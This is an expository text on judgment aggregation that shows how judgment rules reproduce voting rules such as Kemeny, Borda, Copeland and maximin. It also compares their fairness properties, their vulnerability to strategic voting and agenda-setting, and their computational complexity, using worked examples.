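If several majorities are the same size, the ranked-agenda rule may give different results depending on the order in which it considers them. Lang and Slavkovik count every judgment set that some order would produce as an outcome.

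All four rules return the majority judgment whenever the constraint permits it. In Slavkovik's example, five voters rank the alternatives acdb, bcda, dacb, abdc and dacb. Alternative a beats b and c by 4 to 1, d beats a, b and c by 3 to 2, and c beats b by 3 to 2. These majorities form the ranking dacb, so all four rules elect d under the ranking constraint. They also elect d under Lang and Slavkovik's winner constraint.

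### Voting rules from the ranking constraint

The rules can disagree when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives abcd, dabc and bcda. All three place b above c, and majorities of two to one place a above b, a above c, b above d, c above d and d above a. No ranking fits all six majorities, because a beats b, b beats d and d beats a.

The *Slater rule* finds the rankings that overturn the fewest pairwise majorities and elects the alternatives at the top of those rankings. This is the max-num rule under the ranking constraint. In the example, every cycle contains the majority for d over a, so overturning that one is enough. The resulting ranking is abcd, so a wins.

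For each ranking, the *Kemeny rule* counts how many voters agree with it on each pair of alternatives and adds up these numbers. It elects the top alternative of the ranking with the highest total. This is the median rule under the ranking constraint. The ranking abcd again has the highest total, 12 out of a possible 18.

The *ranked pairs* rule takes the pairwise majorities from largest to smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle. This matches the ranked-agenda rule step by step. Here the unanimous majority for b over c comes first, and the other five are equal in size. Depending on the order in which the rule takes those five, the winner can be a, b or d, but not c.

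Lang and Slavkovik prove that, under the ranking constraint, the max-set rule elects exactly the alternatives in the *top cycle*. This is the smallest group of alternatives whose members all beat every alternative outside it. Equivalently, an alternative belongs to the top cycle if a chain of majority wins leads from it to every other alternative.

To see why, suppose that chains of wins lead from x to every other alternative. We can choose wins that form such chains without containing a cycle, and then add other majority answers until no more can be added consistently. Alternative x stays on top because adding an answer that puts some alternative y above x would complete a cycle with the chain from x to y.

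Suppose no chain leads from x to some alternative y. Then y must beat x directly. If a judgment set puts x on top, we can add "y over x" to its majority answers without completing a cycle, because a cycle would need a chain from x to y. The set therefore doesn't keep as many majority answers as it could, so the max-set rule rejects it.

In the example, c beats d, d beats a, a beats b and b beats c, so all four alternatives belong to the top cycle. The max-set rule thus allows c to win even though every voter prefers b to c.

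### Copeland and maximin from the winner constraint

The *Copeland rule* elects the alternatives with the most pairwise wins. Lang and Slavkovik obtain it from the max-num rule, which also gives the Slater rule, by replacing the ranking constraint with the winner constraint.

To prove this, we count the majorities we must overturn if we put x on top. We must overturn every contest that x lost, but we can keep all remaining majority answers because the constraint allows any pattern among the other alternatives. The number of overturned majorities is therefore the number of x's defeats. Every alternative has the same number of opponents and there are no ties, so the alternatives with the fewest defeats also have the most wins. In the three-voter example, a and b each lose once and c and d each lose twice, so a and b are the Copeland winners, whereas Slater's rule elects only a.

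The max-set rule becomes much less decisive. If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins alone, and otherwise all the alternatives tie. The best judgment set with x on top omits only the majority answers that rank another alternative above x. Without a Condorcet winner, every alternative has at least one such defeat, so for any two of these sets, each contains a majority answer that the other omits, and neither is better.

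Under the winner constraint, the ranked-agenda rule gives *maximin*, which elects the alternative that gets the most votes in its worst pairwise contest. The ranked-agenda rule accepts majority answers from the largest majority to the smallest, and each accepted answer places one alternative above another. The winner constraint requires some alternative to have nothing above it, so once only one such alternative is left, the rule skips any answer that would place another above it. This alternative wins, and it is the one whose worst defeat is the smallest.

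Ranked pairs and maximin can disagree sharply. Consider nine voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | dabc |
| 1 | abcd |
| 1 | dbca |
| 2 | bcad |
| 1 | dcab |
| 2 | cabd |

Alternatives a, b and c form a cycle of six-to-three majorities, and each of them beats d by five to four. Ranked pairs keeps two majorities from the cycle, skips the third, and then places all three alternatives above d. The winner is a, b or c, depending on which majority the rule skips.

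Under the winner constraint, the rule can accept the entire cycle, because d could still be on top. Each of a, b and c then has another alternative above it, so only d can be on top, and the rule must reject all three majorities against d. Maximin therefore elects d, even though d loses to every other alternative by majority.

### Why the Borda count needs tied losers

Lang and Slavkovik also applied the median rule to their winner constraint and got a voting rule they did not recognise. Putting x on top reduces total agreement only by overturning x's defeats. Overturning a vote of 15 to 10, for example, reduces it by five. The rule therefore elects the alternative whose defeats have the smallest total margin.

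The Borda count, by contrast, also takes margins of victory into account. An alternative's Borda score is the total number of votes it receives across its pairwise contests, because each voter gives it one point for every alternative they rank below it.

Lang and Slavkovik show that the rules differ with an example of 25 voters. Three rank the alternatives abcde, and two each submit bcade, cabde, edabc, edbca, edcab, adebc, deabc, eadbc, cbade, cbdea and cbead. The totals are:

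| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total margin of victory | 10 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Total margin of defeat | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Borda score | 52 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 48 |
| Most agreement with this alternative on top | 134 | 135 | 135 | 133 | 133 |

The Borda winner is a, which has two large victories. The median rule ignores the size of those victories and elects b and c. Lang and Slavkovik print c and e as the winners, but the rankings they list give b and c.

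Endriss recovers the Borda count by requiring, in addition to the winner constraint, that all the losers be tied. Each possible winner then has only one permitted judgment set on the agenda of "at least as good as" questions. If x wins, that set rejects every proposition that another alternative is at least as good as x, and accepts every other proposition.

Suppose there are m alternatives. We can count how often this judgment set agrees with one voter's ranking by dividing the questions into three groups:

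- On the m questions that compare an alternative with itself, both answer yes.
- On the (m − 1)(m − 2) questions that compare two different losers, the group always answers yes and the voter answers yes to exactly half. They agree on half of these questions, whichever alternative wins.
- For each loser y, two questions compare x with y. The voter agrees with the group on both if they rank x above y, and on neither if they rank y above x.

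Total agreement with the voter is therefore a constant plus twice x's Borda score from that voter, which is the number of alternatives the voter ranks below x. The median rule maximizes the sum of this agreement over all voters, so it elects the alternative with the highest total Borda score.

Slavkovik's five-voter example shows how much the treatment of the losers matters:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
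| Borda score | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Agreement with losers tied, out of 80 | 55 | 45 | 47 | 53 |
| Most agreement with losers unrestricted, out of 30 | 19 | 15 | 16 | 20 |

With the losers tied, a wins, although d beats every other alternative. The median rule always returns the majority judgment when the constraint allows it. But the majority judgment puts some losers above others whenever there are three or more alternatives, so Endriss's constraint excludes it. The median rule therefore no longer has to elect the Condorcet winner.

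Kemeny and Borda are also connected because both minimise swaps of neighbouring alternatives on the ballots. The Kemeny ranking is the one that takes the fewest swaps in total to put on every ballot. The Borda winner is the alternative that takes the fewest swaps in total to move to the top of every ballot, a result that Endriss traces to Farkas and Nitzan (1979). In the five-voter example, turning every ballot into dacb takes ten swaps. Putting a first on every ballot takes five, and putting d first takes six.

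The Copeland result holds for both versions of the constraint. If we repeat Endriss's count with the majority judgment in place of a voter's ranking, the agreement is a constant plus twice the number of x's wins. Counting only defeats gives the same order, because wins and defeats add up to the same number for every alternative. The total of an alternative's margins of victory and defeat, however, can differ from one alternative to another.

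It also makes no difference for Borda or Copeland whether the losers are tied or not comparable. Chingoma, Endriss and de Haan (2022) prove this in *Simulating Multiwinner Voting Rules in Judgment Aggregation*, which extends both results to committee elections.

Maximin does depend on the version. *A Note on Embedding Voting Rules into Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, 2015) lists it as the result of the ranked-agenda rule with the losers tied, but the five-voter example contradicts this. The largest majorities in that example are for a over b and a over c. Because the constraint ties the losers with one another, accepting the majority's view that b is not at least as good as a forces a to be the winner. The ranked-agenda rule therefore elects a, whereas maximin elects d. Maximin needs Lang and Slavkovik's version, in which the losers are unrestricted.

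We can also change the ballots. Suppose each voter names only a favourite, and we treat the other alternatives as not comparable. If the losers are tied in the group's judgment set, that set agrees with a ballot on two more questions when its winner is the voter's favourite than when it is not. The median rule therefore elects the alternative with the most first places, which is *plurality* voting. Zwicker's *Universal and Symmetric Scoring Rules for Binary Relations* takes a similar approach and treats plurality, Kemeny, approval voting and a rule related to Borda as versions of a single rule with different permitted ballots and outcomes.

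### Checking the uncovered set and the Young rule

Endriss (2018) also states that the max-set rule gives the *uncovered set* when the losers are tied. One alternative covers another if it beats everything the other beats, and the uncovered set contains every alternative that no other alternative covers. This result does not follow from the paper's definitions.

Suppose three voters have the rankings abcd, bcad and cabd. By majority, a, b and c form a cycle, and each beats d. Since d beats nothing, the others cover it, so the uncovered set is a, b and c. The max-set rule would also exclude d only if some other judgment set kept every agreement with the majority that we get by putting d on top.

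None does. The majority holds that c is at least as good as a. The judgment set with d on top accepts this because it ties a with c, but the set with a on top rejects it. Similarly, the majority holds that a is at least as good as b, which the set with b on top rejects, and that b is at least as good as c, which the set with c on top rejects. The max-set rule therefore elects all four alternatives, as it does under Lang and Slavkovik's version.

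The rule excludes an alternative only if it loses to every other alternative and there is also a Condorcet winner. The judgment sets for two possible winners, x and w, differ only on whether other alternatives are at least as good as x or at least as good as w. The majority agrees with exactly one of the two sets on each of these questions. So w's set can replace x's only if the majority agrees with w's set on every question, which requires w to beat every other alternative and x to lose to every other alternative.

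The max-set rule with tied losers can differ from the uncovered set even when voters are unanimous. If every voter ranks a first, b second and c third, the uncovered set contains only a, but the rule elects both a and b. Lang and Slavkovik's version elects only a.

The error is at the end of Endriss's proof, which compares the sets of alternatives that each candidate beats. The max-set rule has to compare sets of answers instead. "c beats a" and "c beats b" involve the same opponent, c, but they answer different questions, so the rule cannot treat them as the same.

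The 2015 working paper instead listed a refined Condorcet rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise elects every alternative except one that loses every contest. This rule also excludes d in the example, so it doesn't match either. Chingoma and colleagues use the 2018 model, but their results for committees do not include the uncovered set.

The sources also disagree about the *Young rule*, which elects the alternative that needs the fewest voters removed to become a Condorcet winner. The corresponding judgment rule removes the fewest people needed to make the majority judgment consistent with the constraint. Slavkovik's lecture notes list Young under the ranking constraint. Lang and Slavkovik's summary table lists "weak Young" there, but their Proposition 5 places it under the winner constraint.

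The proposition is correct. Removing one voter from an odd number leaves an even number, so pairwise votes can be tied. The winner constraint then requires only that no alternative beat x, which is the requirement used by the weak Young rule. In the Condorcet profile abc, bca and cab, removing the second voter leaves a tied with c and ahead of b. This is enough for weak Young, but the ordinary Young rule requires the winner to beat every other alternative, so we have to remove another voter before a can win.

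Under the ranking constraint, the judgment rule matches neither version of Young's rule. Suppose the rankings are adbc, dbca and dcab. Alternative d beats all the others, so both versions elect only d, without removing anyone. But a, b and c form a cycle below d, so the judgment rule has to remove a voter to satisfy the ranking constraint. If it removes the second, a ties with d and c and beats b, so a can be on top as well. The judgment rule therefore elects both a and d.

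With these corrections, the results for the four main rules are as follows. The winners are those for the earlier profile abcd, dabc and bcda:

| Judgment rule | Under the ranking constraint | Winners | Under the winner constraint | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-set | Top cycle | a, b, c, d | Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise everyone (losers unrestricted) | a, b, c, d |
| Max-num | Slater | a | Copeland (either version) | a, b |
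| Median | Kemeny | a | Borda (losers tied) | b |
| Ranked-agenda | Ranked pairs | a, b, d | Maximin (losers unrestricted) | a, b, d |

### Other ways to generalise Borda

Endriss's method reproduces the Borda count in elections, but it does not provide a new rule for other agendas. A court that used it to get something like Borda would be using the median rule, which also generalises the Kemeny rule. Two other approaches are meant to produce a rule that is specifically like Borda.

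In *Scoring rules for judgment aggregation*, Dietrich (2011) keeps the ranking constraint but changes the weight of each answer. The method, *reversal scoring*, gives an accepted proposition a score equal to the smallest number of answers the person would have to change to reject it consistently. A rejected proposition scores zero. The group adopts the permitted judgment set whose propositions have the highest total score.

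For a voter who ranks acdb, rejecting "a over b" means moving b past d, c and a, which reverses three answers. The proposition therefore scores 3, which is the difference between the voter's Borda points for a and for b, and the same holds for any pair. Summed over all voters, the score for "x over y" minus the score for "y over x" equals x's Borda score minus y's. The best choice for each pair therefore puts the alternative with the higher Borda score on top, and these choices always form a ranking, possibly with ties for the group to break.

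In the five-voter example, a majority of three voters ranks d immediately above a, so "d over a" scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The other two rank a above d with one alternative in between, so "a over d" scores 2 + 2 = 4. Reversal scoring gives the ranking adcb, which is also the order of the Borda scores.

The same method works in the contract case. Judge 3 accepts both premises and would have to change two answers to reject either, because the verdict would change too. Judge 1 finds a contract but no breach, and could reject the contract without changing anything else. The scores are:

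| | Contract | No contract | Breach | No breach | Liable | Not liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Judge 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Judge 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The opinions of judges 1 and 2 each total 9, while judge 3's opinion and the opinion that rejects everything each total 8. Reversal scoring therefore gives a verdict of not liable, but leaves a tie over which premise to reject. The median rule and the other three rules that stay close to the majority all give a tie among the three judges' opinions, so none of them settles the verdict.

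Dietrich also shows that a scoring method other than reversal scoring extends Borda. It counts how many non-overlapping groups of a person's judgments entail a proposition. For the voter who ranks acdb, "a over b" follows from itself, from "a over c" and "c over b" together, and from "a over d" and "d over b" together, so it again scores 3. The two methods always agree on rankings, and also in the contract case, but they give different results on some other agendas.

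The other approach separates the consistent part of the votes from the cyclical part. Dietrich describes how Zwicker developed it from a geometric account of the Borda rule. Suppose four voters rank abc, two rank bca and three rank cab. Then a beats b by five votes, b beats c by three, and c beats a by one. The average margin around the cycle is three. Subtracting three from each margin leaves a ahead of b by two, b level with c, and a ahead of c by two. This matches the Borda scores, which are 11 for a and 8 each for b and c.

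Extending this method to other agendas requires a general definition of the part to subtract. Dietrich reports that the method had worked for simple agendas but that no one had found such a definition. Duddy, Piggins and Zwicker (2014), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations: a Borda-like approach*, apply the method to yes-or-no evaluations and obtain what they call the *mean rule*. They also derive this rule from Dietrich's approach, which starts from a different idea. In Endriss's view, the mean rule is similar in spirit to the Borda rule but does not fully reproduce it.

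The choice between the approaches depends partly on what a generalisation should preserve. Dietrich's rule preserves the idea that judgments count for more when they are harder to give up, but Endriss objects that its definition is complicated, whereas Borda is simple to compute. Anyone who doubts that Borda points measure strength of preference has a similar reason to doubt reversal scores.

### Whether the matches are built in

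Lang and Slavkovik consider the objection that their results are pointless because the judgment rules were designed to produce them. They admit this is partly true. The ranked-agenda rule, for example, follows the same procedure as ranked pairs, so it would be surprising if the two differed on the preference agenda. They reply that a match with an established voting rule still suggests that the judgment rule is a natural generalisation and helps predict its properties.

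The objection is strongest for the ranking constraint, where three of the four matches follow almost directly from the definitions. It is weaker for the winner constraint, because choosing a judgment rule to match Slater or ranked pairs also fixes what that rule does when the losers no longer have to form a ranking. The rule matching Slater then gives Copeland, and the one matching ranked pairs gives maximin. This is a further result, and in each case it connects two voting rules with quite different definitions.

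However, the winner constraint can be defined in different ways. Lang and Slavkovik's version gives Copeland and maximin but not Borda, while Endriss's gives Copeland and Borda but not maximin. Pairing Kemeny with Borda therefore requires a different decision about the losers than pairing ranked pairs with maximin. Endriss's version has a justification besides the voting rules it produces, since an election for one post need not decide anything about the losers. But the same reason could support leaving the losers unrestricted.

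Lang and Slavkovik also point out that matching a voting rule is trivial if we can define the judgment rule however we like, since it could copy the voting rule on the preference agenda and do anything elsewhere. They propose a stricter test, in which the judgment rule must give the same results if we rename the propositions. All the judgment rules they study pass, but they suspect that some well-known voting rules have no counterpart that passes.

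## Fairness conditions, manipulation and computing time in the two theories

A judgment rule that reproduces a voting rule on the preference agenda may lose that voting rule's good properties on other agendas. For example, a winning candidate under the Borda count never loses because a voter ranks it higher. Reversal scoring reproduces the Borda count, but it can make the group abandon an answer because one more person has adopted it. Lang and colleagues tested ten judgment rules against six conditions, most of which generalise conditions on voting rules.

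### Condorcet winners and majority preservation

A voting rule is *Condorcet-consistent* if it elects only the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The matching condition for judgment rules is *majority preservation*, which requires a rule to return only the majority judgment whenever that judgment meets the constraint. If some questions are tied, the rule must return every permitted way of completing the majority's answers.

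Slavkovik's lecture notes state that a Condorcet winner exists if and only if the majority judgment meets the ranking constraint. With an odd number of voters, the "if" direction is correct, because when the majorities form a ranking, the alternative at the top beats all the others. The "only if" direction is false. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives dabc, dbca and dcab. Everyone puts d first, so d is the Condorcet winner, but the majorities among a, b and c form a cycle. Slavkovik's argument proves only that there must be a cycle when there is no Condorcet winner.

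Majority preservation and Condorcet consistency therefore match only under the winner constraint with unrestricted losers. The majority judgment then meets the constraint exactly when a Condorcet winner exists, so a majority-preserving rule must elect it. Lang and colleagues call majority preservation slightly stronger even here, because it also fixes the group's answers about the losers.

Under the ranking constraint, a rule can preserve majorities and still fail to be Condorcet-consistent. For example, the judgment version of the Young rule can elect another alternative alongside the Condorcet winner.

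Reversal scoring does not preserve majorities, because the Borda count can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. The *max-Hamming rule*, which chooses the outcome whose largest distance from any voter is smallest, does not preserve them either. If 99 voters rank cba and one ranks abc, neither ranking wins, because they differ on all three questions. The other four rankings tie for the win, because each differs from every ballot on at most two.

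### Unanimity, monotonicity and reinforcement

A rule satisfies *strong unanimity* if every outcome includes all the answers that everybody gives, and *weak unanimity* if at least one of the tied outcomes includes them. The ranked-agenda rule satisfies strong unanimity because it considers unanimous answers first. These answers can't conflict with one another, since each person holds all of them.

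The median rule can overrule a unanimous group. The following example is based on one that Lang and colleagues use for the max-num rule:

| | p | if p, then q or r | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Person 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Person 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | no |

The majority judgment is inconsistent. We can repair it by rejecting p, which loses three units of agreement, or by changing one of the other answers, which loses one. Suppose we extend the agenda with more blocks of three questions like the last three, each with its own q and r but the same p. If we keep p, we must change one answer in every block. With four blocks this loses four units of agreement, while rejecting p still loses three. The median rule therefore rejects p, although all three people accept it. The max-num rule counts overturned majorities whatever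 their size, so it rejects p as soon as there are two blocks.

The Kemeny rule never reverses a unanimous preference between two alternatives. Suppose every voter places x above y, but a collective ranking places y above x. Swapping x and y in that ranking increases its agreement with every voter on that pair. The swap causes no overall loss of agreement on comparisons with an alternative z ranked between them, because a voter who places y above z also places x above z, and one who places z above x also places z above y. The original ranking therefore does not maximize total agreement, so it cannot be a Kemeny ranking. The rule respects unanimity because rankings are transitive, a property that other agendas may lack.

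Reversal scoring fails for a different reason. Another example from Lang and colleagues has thirteen questions and only four permitted judgment sets. Three people each accept the last question and four others that nobody else accepts. The fourth permitted set rejects everything. Each person would have to change five answers to drop something they accept, but eight to accept something that only another person accepts. The rule therefore gives more weight to their rejections and returns the set that rejects everything, including the question they all accepted.

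*Monotonicity* requires that if every outcome includes a given answer, and one person switches to that answer without changing any others, every outcome must still include it. This requirement is modest because the constraint often prevents anyone from changing only one answer. For example, a judge who finds a contract, a breach and liability cannot change any one of these findings alone. Reversal scoring and the *minimal-change rule*, which alters as few individual answers as possible to make the majority judgment consistent, still violate it. Slavkovik's notes list the minimal-change rule as monotonic, but Lang and colleagues give a counterexample with sixteen questions.

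*Reinforcement* requires that if a rule returns some of the same outcomes for two separate groups, it must return exactly those shared outcomes when the groups merge. Suppose three voters rank abc, three rank bca and three rank cab. The max-num rule returns all three rankings, because each overturns one majority. For a tenth voter who ranks abc, the rule returns only abc, so it should also return only abc for the merged group. But the merged group's majorities still form a cycle, of 7 to 3, 7 to 3 and 6 to 4, and the max-num rule still returns a three-way tie. The median rule overturns the smallest majority and returns abc. It always satisfies reinforcement, because an outcome's total agreement in the merged group is the sum of its totals in the two groups.

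The table also includes *homogeneity*, which requires the outcome to stay the same if we copy every ballot the same number of times, and *LexiMax*, a version of the ranked-agenda rule that keeps as many majorities as possible at each level of support.

| Rule | Majority preservation | Unanimity | Monotonicity | Reinforcement | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-set | yes | weak only | yes | no | yes |
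| Max-num | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Median | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ranked-agenda | yes | strong | yes | no | yes |
| LexiMax | yes | strong | yes | no | yes |
| Young | yes | strong | yes | no | no |
| Minimal-change | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Reversal scoring | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Max-Hamming | no | no | yes | no | yes |

Lang and colleagues say that one rule dominates another if it satisfies every condition the other does and at least one more. No rule dominates the median, ranked-agenda or LexiMax rules. Lang and colleagues admit the comparison is somewhat arbitrary, since a different list of conditions could change it. Under their list, choosing between the median and ranked-agenda rules means choosing between reinforcement and unanimity.

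### What singles out the Kemeny and median rules

In 1978, H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved that the Kemeny rule is the only Condorcet-consistent preference aggregation rule that satisfies reinforcement and *neutrality* (treating all alternatives alike). Lang and colleagues point out that the max-set, max-num, ranked-agenda, minimal-change and Young rules therefore cannot satisfy reinforcement.

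The theorem is about collective rankings and does not extend to winners. Consider two groups of voters:

| Ranking | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 4 | 0 |
| bca | 3 | 0 |
| acb | 0 | 5 |
| cba | 0 | 4 |
| bac | 0 | 4 |

The Kemeny ranking is abc in the first group and acb in the second, so both groups elect a. But in the merged group, b beats both a and c by 11 to 9, so b wins. This violates reinforcement for winners but not for rankings, because the two groups returned different rankings. Young and Levenglick proved that every Condorcet-consistent voting rule violates reinforcement for winners when there are three or more alternatives.

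*The Median Rule in Judgment Aggregation* (Nehring and Pivato, 2022) shows that, under certain technical conditions, the median rule is the only judgment aggregation rule that satisfies reinforcement, continuity and *ensemble supermajority efficiency*. Continuity prevents a small group from overturning the result of a sufficiently large one. Supermajority efficiency compares outcomes by counting how many of their answers have at least 50 percent support, how many have at least 60 percent, and so on for every level. The group should not choose an outcome if another permitted one has at least as many answers at every level and more at some level. "Ensemble" means that the condition must also hold when we pool the answers from several separate decisions.

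Both theorems combine reinforcement with a condition about majorities, but only Young and Levenglick use neutrality. Renaming the candidates turns one ranking problem into another of the same form. A general agenda may have no such symmetry, since swapping "contract" and "liable" would change the legal doctrine. The other conditions in a theorem for all agendas therefore have to be stronger.

### Voting strategically

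A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ballot. The Borda count with ties broken in favour of a is not strategy-proof. If three voters rank abc and two rank bca, b beats a by 7 points to 6. If one of the three reports acb instead, b loses a point and a wins on the tie-break.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that this problem is general. If a voting rule accepts every profile of rankings, always selects a single winner, and allows at least three alternatives to win, it can be strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship.

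A ranking shows what a voter wants, at least if the voter cares only about who wins, but a judgment set shows what a person believes, so it doesn't determine whether the person would gain from a lie. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List therefore begin with a definition based on opportunity. They call a rule *manipulable* if someone who disagrees with the group's answer to a question could reverse that answer by submitting a false judgment set, even if the person has no wish to do so.

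Dietrich and List prove that a rule accepting every profile is non-manipulable exactly when it satisfies independence and a form of monotonicity. This form of monotonicity requires that extra support for an answer never causes the group to drop it. Mongin counts protection against manipulation in favour of independence, and the theorem makes that protection precise.

On a path-connected agenda, this leads to a result like Gibbard and Satterthwaite's. Suppose the rule always gives complete and consistent judgments, and each proposition that is neither necessarily true nor necessarily false wins in some profile and loses in another. If a proposition wins in one profile, monotonicity and independence imply that it also wins when everybody accepts it, so the rule respects unanimity. By Nehring and Puppe's theorem, the rule must then be a dictatorship.

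This result applies to rankings of three or more alternatives but not to the contract agenda, where the unanimity rule is again an exception. A judge who believes there was a breach can do no more for that finding than vote for it, and a judge who doubts it can already block it by voting against it, so neither gains by lying.

To determine when an opportunity to manipulate gives people an incentive to do so, Dietrich and List assume that people want the group to agree with them on certain questions. A person likes one outcome at least as much as another if it matches their judgments on every one of those questions where the other does. The questions may be the whole agenda or only part of it, such as the premises for a *reason-oriented* judge or the verdict for an *outcome-oriented* judge.

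Suppose the court votes on the premises and deduces the verdict:

| | Honest answers: contract, breach | Best votes for an outcome-oriented judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes, no | no, no |
| Judge 2 | no, yes | no, no |
| Judge 3 | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| Majority | yes, yes | no, no |
| Verdict | liable | not liable |

Judge 1 believes there was a contract but no breach. If judge 1 falsely denies the contract, the court rejects that premise by two votes to one and the defendant escapes liability. A reason-oriented judge would gain nothing from this, because in judge 1's view the court would now be wrong about the contract, and its finding on the breach would not change. For an outcome-oriented judge who opposes liability, voting no on both premises is never worse than any other vote, however the others vote.

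If all three judges are outcome-oriented and vote in this way, the premise-based procedure gives the same verdict as a direct vote on liability. Dietrich and List prove this equivalence more generally. However, the court need not publish any reasons after a direct vote, whereas after the strategic premise vote it publishes that there was no contract and no breach, even though two of the three judges believe there was a contract and two believe there was a breach.

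The choice of rule also affects manipulation when the answers are numbers. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List describe three experts who estimate a country's output per worker at 116,000, 87,000 and 106,000 euros. The average is 103,000. The second expert could lower it to exactly 87,000 by reporting 39,000, but no lower report would change the middle estimate of 106,000. Taking the middle value for each variable separately is the same as majority voting when the questions are yes-or-no, but it is different from the median rule. Like majority voting, it can produce inconsistent results. The experts' middle estimates for output per worker and the number of workers multiply to 2,756 billion euros, but their middle estimate for total output is 2,900 billion.

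### Adding questions to the agenda

The person who draws up the agenda can manipulate a decision without casting a vote. Slavkovik gives an example with the Young rule, adapted here to a panel of seventeen judges. Six find both a contract and a breach, four find only a contract, and seven find only a breach. The majority judgment is therefore inconsistent. The panel must also decide an unrelated question, whether to publish its proceedings. The first ten judges support publication and the other seven oppose it.

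On its own, publication passes by ten votes to seven. If it is on the same agenda as the contract case, the Young rule removes three of the first ten judges, the smallest number that makes the other answers consistent. Publication is then tied at seven votes each, and the rule returns some outcomes that include publication and some that don't. Someone who wanted to avoid a decision on publication could do so by combining the agendas.

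Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, propose a condition that prevents this. Suppose we can divide an agenda into two parts so that any permitted set of answers to one is compatible with any permitted set of answers to the other. A rule satisfies *agenda separability* if applying it to each part and combining the results gives the same outcomes as applying it to the whole agenda. In their example, people label one photograph as showing Paris or not and another as showing Rome or not, with reasons such as whether they can see the Eiffel Tower or the Colosseum. Opinions about the second photograph should not affect the label of the first.

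Agenda separability is weaker than independence, because it still allows the group to consider answers to logically related questions. It also gives some protection against strategic voting, since nobody can influence the outcome on one part of the agenda by lying about the other. Lang and colleagues prove that the max-set, max-num, median, ranked-agenda, minimal-change and reversal-scoring rules satisfy it. The max-Hamming rule does not, and Slavkovik's notes show that the Young rule does not either.

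The protection ends where the new question has a logical link to the old ones. In the contract case, the outcome closest to the judges' answers already depended on whether the redundant question about liability counted. Under the median rule, an organiser could go further and add a second question about the verdict, such as whether the defendant owes damages, if that follows automatically from liability. The table gives each outcome's total number of disagreements with the judges:

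| Questions about the verdict | Contract and breach | Contract only | Breach only | Neither | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | liable |
| One | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | tie |
| Two | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | not liable |

Each extra question increases the weight of the verdict, which two of the three judges reject. A group that uses the median rule must therefore decide whether all its questions deserve equal weight.

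Agenda separability gives elections no protection against the effects of adding a candidate. Transitivity connects the three comparisons among any three alternatives, and these triples overlap, so we cannot divide the preference agenda into independent parts. A new candidate adds comparisons linked to the old ones, and under the Borda count this can change the order of the existing candidates.

### Why the Borda count is easier to compute than Kemeny

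The median rule gives the Borda count when its outcomes are possible winners and the Kemeny rule when its outcomes are rankings. With m alternatives, there are m possible winners but m! rankings. For twenty alternatives, the Borda count requires comparing 20 totals, whereas checking every ranking for Kemeny would require comparing about 2.4 quintillion.

The number of outcomes is only part of the explanation, as a third constraint shows. Lang and Slavkovik's winner constraint, which leaves the losers unrestricted, allows even more outcomes than the ranking constraint when there are ten alternatives:

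| Constraint on the group | Permitted outcomes with ten alternatives | What the median rule elects |
|---|---|---|
| One winner, losers tied | 10 | the Borda winner |
| A complete ranking | 3,628,800 | the Kemeny winner |
| One winner, losers unrestricted | about 687 billion | the alternative with the smallest total margin of defeat |

The last case is still easy, because we only need to add up each alternative's defeats. Under the ranking constraint that isn't enough, because overturning one majority can make it necessary to overturn others. No known algorithm always finds the best combination quickly.

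### How hard the other rules are

Computer scientists call a problem easy if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can easily check a proposed solution, even if finding one may be hard. An example is *Boolean satisfiability*, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of yes-or-no answers makes a logical formula true. On a general agenda, just finding an answer set that meets the constraint can be as hard as SAT.

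Endriss, de Haan and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity Landscape of Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation*, analyse the difficulty of computing outcomes for the most important rules. The usual test question is whether at least one of a rule's outcomes contains certain answers. Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo (2023), in *SAT-based Judgment Aggregation*, list the results, which fall into three classes:

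- **Θ₂ᵖ (median, max-num, Young, minimal-change, max-Hamming and reversal scoring).** An ordinary computer could answer the question easily if it had an imaginary device that solved NP problems instantly and could use it a small number of times. That number grows only with the logarithm of the size of the input.
- **Δ₂ᵖ (LexiMax).** The computer may need to use the device many more times, with each use depending on the previous results.
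- **Σ₂ᵖ (max-set and ranked-agenda).** Even checking a proposed solution can be as hard as an NP problem, because it involves showing that no better outcome exists.

These are worst cases for unrestricted constraints. If the constraint can be written using only two-literal clauses and the number of people is odd, every rule that preserves majorities returns the majority judgment, which can be computed by counting. *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (2018) examines restricted ways of writing constraints that can make outcomes easier to compute. Agenda separability also helps, because a computer can solve independent parts one at a time.

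### What solvers can compute in practice

Software for SAT problems often runs much faster than the worst case suggests. Conati and colleagues use an extension of SAT called *MaxSAT*, in which some conditions are compulsory and others carry a penalty if the solution violates them. For the median rule, the constraint on the group's answers is compulsory, and the penalty for contradicting a majority's answer is that majority's margin of victory. The program finds the permitted judgment set with the lowest total penalty. Setting every penalty to one gives the max-num rule instead.

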